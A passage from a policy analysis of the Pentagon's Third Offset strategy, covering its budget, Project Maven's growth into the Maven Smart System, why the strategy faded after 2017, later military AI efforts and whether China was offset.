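The Pentagon's fiscal year 2017 budget, released in February 2016, was the first to include money under the Third Offset label. Work said the department would make more "technological bets," according to the Center for the Study of the Drone (2016). Defense News (2016) initially reported that the Third Offset would receive $35 million. A senior official then explained that this covered only its science and technology portion, and that the full amount was $3.6 billion for 2017 and $18 billion over five years. Inside Defense reported the same totals and added that more than $6 billion of the five-year sum was for classified work. This is consistent with the Pentagon's disclosures, which account for $11.7 billion of the $18 billion.

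| Area | Planned over five years | Share of $18 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Countering A2/AD | $3 billion | 17% |
| Submarines and undersea warfare | $3 billion | 17% |
| Human-machine collaboration and teaming | $3 billion | 17% |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | $1.7 billion | 9% |
| Guided munitions | $0.5 billion | 3% |
| Wargaming, concept tests and demonstrations | $0.5 billion | 3% |
| Remainder, apparently classified | $6.3 billion | 35% |

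Human-machine collaboration and teaming, which were central to Work's argument, received $3 billion over five years, a sixth of the total and about a quarter of the disclosed part. Spread evenly, that is $600 million a year, a third less than the request for the SCO and about 0.8 percent of the Pentagon's $71.8 billion research and development request for 2017. The entire Third Offset came to 5 percent of the research request and 0.6 percent of the $582.7 billion the Department of Defense requested in total.

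The true figure for AI could be higher, because some of the classified, cyber and electronic warfare money probably went to learning machines, or lower, because human-machine teaming also included vehicles and other equipment. The Pentagon's comptroller, Mike McCord, said the budget system had no "tag" to show whether a program belonged to the Third Offset. Even the money for countering A2/AD included upgrades to existing weapons. Ben FitzGerald of CNAS told Defense News that submarines and nuclear weapons also fitted the thinking behind the strategy.

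Total research spending did not rise much either. Carter liked to point out that the Pentagon's $72 billion was more than double what Apple, Intel and Google had together spent on research the year before, but the Congressional Research Service calculated that it was less than 1 percent above the 2016 level after inflation. If Work and Carter were making a large bet, they did so by moving money within the research budget, and little of the spending they disclosed went to AI.

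Work had given a different estimate in December 2015. He told his audience not to expect $30 billion in the 2017 budget, but something like $12 billion to $15 billion for wargaming, experiments and demonstrations to test the five building blocks (CNAS, 2015). Defense Daily took this to mean spending in 2017 alone, which would make the eventual request only a quarter to a third of his estimate. He more likely meant the five-year plan that comes with each budget, since $15 billion in one year would have been about a fifth of all Pentagon research spending. If so, the $18 billion was somewhat more than he had predicted, though it also covered much besides experiments. The line for wargaming, concept tests and demonstrations was only $500 million.

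By October 2016 Work was calling the spending "modest investments" to find out what was achievable. That was accurate, since the money was enough for experiments but far too little to equip the armed forces with the learning network he had described.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

Project Maven did more than any other part of the strategy to put AI into daily military use. Work established it in a memo on 26 April 2017, three months into the Trump administration and less than three months before his own departure. Its formal name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and its first job was to sort drone video from the war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

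The military had far more video than people to watch it. Drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed any of the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven used computer vision, software that learns to recognize objects in images, to find and label vehicles, people and other items of interest. Analysts could then check the labels instead of watching every hour of video, which was human-machine collaboration in Work's sense. The task was narrow, with plenty of data and an obvious military customer.

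Google was an early partner in Maven, the kind of partnership Work and Carter had wanted with Silicon Valley. In 2018 its employees protested that the company should not be in "the business of war," and Google withdrew from the project. Gentile and colleagues call this a blow to the Pentagon's plan to rely on civilian technology companies. Carter had brought the chairman of Google's parent company onto his advisory board, but good relations with executives did not guarantee that engineers would agree to do the work. Maven continued, and Palantir, a data-analysis company willing to do military work, stepped in shortly afterward and became the main contractor.

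### Maven in 2025 and 2026

Maven grew from a tool for labeling video into a platform for planning and carrying out attacks. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. A user can select a target the software has detected, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. In 2024 the command responsible for the Middle East was drawing on 179 data sources. The Pentagon's AI chief estimated that the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" others, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

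Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. It had about 50,000 by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). By March of that year, every combatant command was using it (Bloomberg Government 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). On 1 October the Marine Corps widened access across the service (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

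The best evidence of what Maven can do comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many people consider the most efficient in US history. The corps needed about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had relied on more than 2,000.

The 2026 war with Iran was a much larger test. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. These numbers are good evidence of speed, but they do not measure how often the software or its users picked the wrong target, or how much the strikes achieved. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the result "magic on the battlefield" but admitted that the department was "not good" at connecting its supply data for a war lasting months.

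In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. Feinberg wanted AI-enabled decisions to be the basis for connecting sensors, weapons and commanders across all the armed services, which is close to the battle network Work had described in 2015. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, for fiscal year 2027. By comparison, in 2016 it had planned $3 billion over five years for all human-machine collaboration and teaming.

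*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports a former senior defense official's concern that Maven might go from suggesting targets for people to review to directing attacks. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University thought Maven had succeeded because it had so little structure, and that making it a formal program could stifle it. If she is right, Work's decision to start with a small team outside the normal buying process mattered as much as the choice of AI.

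The Pentagon's dependence on commercial companies caused another conflict. Maven's language tools ran on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude and removed the company's limits on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Meanwhile, the Pentagon reached agreements with other companies, including Google, to supply AI for its classified networks.

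## Why the strategy faded after 2017 and what outlasted it

Carter left office with President Obama on 20 January 2017, but President Trump's defense secretary, the retired Marine general James Mattis, kept Work as deputy for another six months. In March, as Work prepared to leave, The Navalist's *Upsetting the Third Offset* questioned the future of a term so closely tied to him.

### How the Third Offset lost its name and its panel

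Work stepped down on 14 July 2017. Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, replaced him five days later and showed much less interest in the strategy. In October, someone at a wargaming workshop asked General Selva, still vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether the Third Offset still existed. Selva said it did, but added that Mattis had told him it was not a strategy. Mattis saw it as a way to find new capabilities, on which the Pentagon could then build strategies. According to Gentile and colleagues, Mattis dropped the label but kept the part he liked, which he reduced to getting information to the right people at the right time.

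Shanahan chaired the ACDP only once. Its members used the meeting to brief him on Project Maven and to argue that the Pentagon should concentrate on AI. The panel last met in June or July 2018, and the Breakfast Club ended too. Kathryn Harris, Hagel's former special assistant, compared Work to a startup founder. Shanahan wanted to make operations routine, and she thought the strategy would have achieved less if he had served before Work.

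The offices that bought technology lasted longer. DIUx dropped "Experimental" from its name in August 2018, and in 2019 Congress blocked an attempt to put the SCO under DARPA.

### Success or neglect

Gentile and colleagues argue that the strategy ended because it had succeeded. Mattis's National Defense Strategy (NDS) of January 2018 adopted its main ideas, so the Pentagon no longer needed the ACDP, a panel for getting around its own bureaucracy. Harris thinks the panel's success had made it unnecessary.

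The dates only partly fit this explanation. Work had left office, and Mattis had stopped using the strategy's name, months before the NDS appeared. The NDS may explain why nobody fought to save the panel in 2018, but it does not explain why the strategy had already lost its sponsor. The explanation also comes largely from people who ran the effort, who had reason to prefer it to the possibility that their new boss was not interested.

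Officials gave a less flattering account at the time. In Foreign Policy's *The Pentagon's Third Offset May Be Dead* (2017), an officer who worked on modernization compared the change to a newlywed taking down a picture of an old girlfriend. Two defense officials said priorities had also changed. Mattis was concentrating on the Islamic State and spent less time than Carter on modernization. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, complained of "no vision for modernization" under the new leadership, although the technology offices were still working.

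The effort depended heavily on Work, whose panel drew its authority from his office. Greg Grant, the aide who directed the ACDP, still defended this top-down approach in *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025). He said the Pentagon has plenty of good ideas, but they go nowhere unless a senior leader champions them. He may well be right, but this approach also meant that a deputy secretary with other interests could end the effort by not holding meetings.

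Work never published the strategy as a single document, which a successor would have had to revise or cancel. People had to piece it together from speeches, memos and budget lines. The Hoover Institution cites the defense scholar Kori Schake's judgment that it was not a well-defined strategy. Grant answered such critics by calling it "a competitive strategy, not a military strategy." He meant it was a way to organize the Pentagon for a long contest in military technology, not a plan for fighting a war.

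The name also caused trouble. Grant recalled that Work was wary of giving the effort a "brand," but chose the word "offset" because it evoked the last time the department had rallied against a specific adversary. By September 2016 Work was complaining that it "drives me crazy" when people equated the Third Offset with AI and autonomy. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, suspected that Work was overstating his objection, since he had talked about almost nothing else in Brussels that April.

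Work's departure mattered more than the loss of the strategy's name. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, found that Mattis's Pentagon was largely continuing the same approaches after dropping the label. *Bob Work has an idea to improve artificial intelligence* (Cebul, 2018) reports that Work agreed, saying in a podcast that the department's thinking was still consistent with his original vision.

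### Ships, aircraft and the armed services

Work had also failed to win over the armed services. Grant blamed the Navy's wish for more ships and the Air Force's attachment to fighter jets. Both services planned to fight their way through China's defenses, and Grant thought they kept to that plan because it justified the forces they already favored. Work's team wanted to make those defenses irrelevant. Grant was not neutral, and the services had a reasonable case for preferring existing ships and aircraft to a network that had not been built. Still, his account fits what the government bought next.

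By December 2017, Trump and Congress were pushing for more than 70 additional ships, more fighters, more troops and a trillion-dollar upgrade of the nuclear arsenal, Foreign Policy reported. Congress had just added about $24 billion to the defense budget for ships, warplanes, missile defense and a bigger Army and Marine Corps. Work objected that buying the same kinds of forces "does not appreciably change the calculus" of winning a war. He wanted to improve the existing force before expanding it.

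Hagel had presented the initiative as a way to keep the military's edge with fewer resources. A growing budget weakened that argument, because the services could ask for more of what they already had without first choosing what to give up. The military problem remained after the strategy faded. David Ochmanek, who ran wargames at RAND, told senators that month that US forces lacked what they needed to beat China and Russia in those games, and that "the gap is widening."

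### A plan without a theory of victory

Hasik, who taught at the National Defense University, thought the strategy had a deeper flaw. A good strategy needs a theory of victory, a concise explanation of how the things a country buys and does will lead it to win. He could not find one in the Third Offset. Swarms of drones might make up for an enemy's larger numbers, but distance was harder to overcome unless fleets of robots were permanently stationed in Eastern Europe and the western Pacific.

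Hasik also questioned whether the strategy would favor the United States. American expeditions rely on ports, large airbases, aircraft carriers and huge stocks of supplies, all of which make good targets, so cheap and widely available autonomous precision weapons could help China more. Hasik compared this to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which was so advanced that it made every older battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own, and almost gave Germany hope of catching up.

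Ylli Bajraktari, Work's former aide, insisted in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025) that the strategy did have a theory of victory, which was deterrence by denial. US forces would find and stop an attack faster than the enemy could achieve its aims, even inside the enemy's defenses. That describes the result Work wanted, but not how US forces would get it. Six months after leaving office, Work said in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (Manea, 2018) that the new operational concepts were in their "very early stages." He did have a matrix that set four parts of a battle network (sensors, command, weapons and supply) against his five building blocks, and each cell was a place to look for improvements.

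Hasik was right that the Third Offset lacked a way of fighting, but his alternative did not solve Work's problem. He proposed blockading China's maritime trade from a distance to wear down its economy until it accepted a stalemate. The United States could do this with existing weapons while keeping its ships and bases farther from Chinese missiles. But a blockade works slowly, and Bajraktari's main worry was a fait accompli, in which China takes territory before the United States can respond. A blockade would punish China for seizing Taiwan but might not prevent the seizure.

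The Congressional Research Service recorded more practical complaints in December 2017. Some analysts said the strategy set too few priorities and offered a "one-size-fits-all" fix for defense problems. Others expected the outdated procurement system to hold back any new technology because it still deterred commercial companies. A few saw the strategy only as an excuse for more spending. The budget supports the complaint about priorities, because the Pentagon had planned to spend as much on submarines and undersea warfare as on human-machine collaboration and teaming.

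### What the 2018 National Defense Strategy kept

The NDS matched Work's views most clearly on the threat. Its unclassified summary described a period of "strategic atrophy" and said that competition between states, not terrorism, was now the main concern of US national security. It called China a strategic competitor, a phrase the Obama White House had resisted. It also acknowledged that private companies were driving much of the innovation the military needed.

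Work regarded the NDS as essentially the Third Offset, and Grant traced much of its content to conversations between Work and Mattis. Elbridge Colby is a more credible source because he was sharing credit for a document whose drafting he led as a Pentagon official. He told Gentile and colleagues that the department "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset," which had supplied the analysis the NDS built on.

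Gentile and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a direct link and that the shift might have happened anyway. Trump had promised to confront China during the 2016 campaign, and several other senior officials had been moving toward Work's view since 2014. Work most likely gave the Pentagon a ready-made argument when the new administration wanted one.

The NDS supported the bet on AI less strongly. Colby said that it was broader than the Third Offset and less focused on technology. It named AI and autonomy as important technologies alongside hypersonic weapons, directed energy and biotechnology. Autonomous systems came seventh in its list of eight areas for modernization, which began with nuclear forces. The list may not have been in order of priority, but Work had called AI the one competition the United States had to dominate, and the NDS made no claim that strong about AI.

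Selva worried that even this might not last. The ideas were in the NDS but not in the department's institutions, so the next secretary could write a new strategy and leave them out, perhaps without meaning to.

### The Joint AI Center, Replicator and the 2026 AI strategy

The Joint AI Center is arguably the clearest descendant of the Third Offset. Shanahan created it in June 2018, around the time the ACDP last met, to put AI to use across the department. Harris drew "a direct line" from the panel to the center because she believed that Shanahan's briefing on Maven had started the discussions that led to it. Her recollection is plausible, since the center's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation), had run Maven. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a larger office for data and AI.

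The services' new ways of fighting are less clearly a result of the strategy. The Army developed multi-domain operations, which coordinate attacks from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and the Marines reorganized to fight from islands near China. Grant remembered a meeting in Norfolk, Virginia, where the Army's H. R. McMaster remarked that the people who wrote concepts for all the services had never sat in one room. Grant also said that Work's office wanted the Army to fire anti-ship missiles from land, so it slipped a line about the Army's coastal artillery in the 1800s into one of Hagel's speeches. According to Grant, this gave cover to officers who already liked the idea. These memories show that Work encouraged the change, but the services had also been watching China's missiles for themselves.

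Replicator came closer to the force Work had described. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, to counter China's advantage in numbers. Bajraktari called Replicator and "Hellscape," a concept for filling the Taiwan Strait with autonomous systems, "the realization of this vision." The documented connection is narrower, in that the former DIUx ran Replicator and Work had argued for low-cost autonomous systems because missiles such as hypersonic ones were too expensive to buy in quantity. But Hicks was answering the same problem as Work nine years later, with much better technology, and could have reached the same answer without him. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly received only hundreds of systems.

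In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first." It set up seven projects, including one to develop tactics for drone swarms and another to use AI agents in planning and managing battles. These two closely resemble Work's human-machine combat teaming and human-machine collaboration. By 2026, however, almost any plan for military AI would have included both, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Hegseth's strategy drew on Work's. Hegseth was also far more willing than Carter had been to commit the whole department to AI.

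Ukraine has applied Work's ideas most fully in combat. Grant, who had spent two years visiting Ukrainian units, described small attack drones whose pilots tap a target on a screen. Software on the drone then steers it through the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the pilot's connection. Operators retrain their models each night on that day's combat footage, and engineers often send out software to counter new jamming within 48 hours. Work's seven missiles were supposed to learn from an attack in much the same way, but faster and with less human help. Ukraine developed these methods because Russian jamming was destroying thousands of its drones, not because it was following a Pentagon plan. Grant thought the US Army had been slow to follow Ukraine's example.

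### Whether China was offset

Gentile and colleagues proposed three ways to judge the Third Offset: whether it offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, whether its principles reached the 2018 National Defense Strategy, and whether it improved cooperation between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. They judged it a success on the second and third. In 2021 they acknowledged that it had not offset Chinese and Russian capabilities during its short life, but thought it was too early to say whether it ever would.

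The two successes changed how the Pentagon thinks and buys. Work had promised overmatch, however, and changes in thinking count toward that only if they eventually give US forces an advantage.

By 2019 Work himself was describing China as the country with the offset strategy. He and Grant argued in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019) that China had been working since the 1990s to cancel the American lead in technology. In their account, China would first compete from a position of inferiority, then reach rough parity in guided munitions and battle networks, and finally become superior and push US forces out of the western Pacific. Its methods were industrial espionage, attacking US battle networks, striking first with long-range missiles, saving secret weapons for wartime, and leading the world in AI.

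Work and Grant admitted that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way, so the plan is an inference from what China bought and wrote. But China's defense budget clearly grew, by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) noted that the paper also recast the Third Offset as a way to disrupt China's strategy. That was a more defensive purpose than the overmatch Work had promised in 2015.

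The comparison with the Soviet Union had also become less encouraging, because China could afford to keep up in technology. China's economy had reached 63 percent of the size of the American one by 2017, while the Soviet economy was never larger than about 40 percent.

Chinese analysts followed the American debate closely but disagreed about what it meant. According to *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, some saw the strategy as a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, or a hoax to hide American weakness, while others took it seriously as a bid for technological superiority. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, concluded that Chinese defense policymakers were reacting to the strategy, citing major Chinese investments in AI. The Third Offset may have added to China's interest in military AI, but China's military buildup was already two decades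 old by then.

In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of the Chinese military's plans for AI, Kania warned that the United States and China might both fail to establish a clear lead. By October 2018, Work had come to a similar view. He told Strategic Studies Quarterly, in an interview published as *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), that China had already achieved "broad parity" in computer vision, machine learning and language processing. If he was right, the United States had lost much of its head start in AI, the strategy's main technology, within four years of Hagel's speech.

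In late 2026 American companies still had the strongest AI models, but the best downloadable models were Chinese and only months behind. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) listed the regulation of these "increasingly capable" models among the main decisions facing Washington. Work's "fast leader" would have a lead of months, which is useful only to a military that can put new models to use in that time.

AI models are also an uncertain guide to military strength. In the 2018 interview, Work said that during the Cold War the United States could count Soviet tanks and missiles by satellite, while AI is hidden inside weapons and command systems. The two sides might not know who was ahead until they fought. This is a problem for his own theory of deterrence, which depended on demonstrating an advantage.

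Public evidence on the wider military balance does not suggest that China has been offset. In November 2025 Grant said that China had the world's leading missile force and the sensors to direct it, and that it was ahead of the United States in some weapons, including hypersonic missiles. He saw no new American advantage since the 1980s comparable to stealth or guided munitions. Grant had long argued that the Pentagon should do more about China, so he was inclined to see the gap as large. But he had also helped run the Third Offset, which gave him good reason to credit it with closing the gap if he could.

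Bajraktari and Work have kept promoting a successor to the Third Offset. Bajraktari leads the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, with Work on its board of advisers. It proposed a strategy called Offset-X in 2022, which *Offset X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) updated. Bajraktari said in October 2025 that the Third Offset had picked the right technologies and that the task was now to field them quickly and in large numbers. His first priority was a working network to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. The Pentagon had still not delivered such a network ten years after Work described one.
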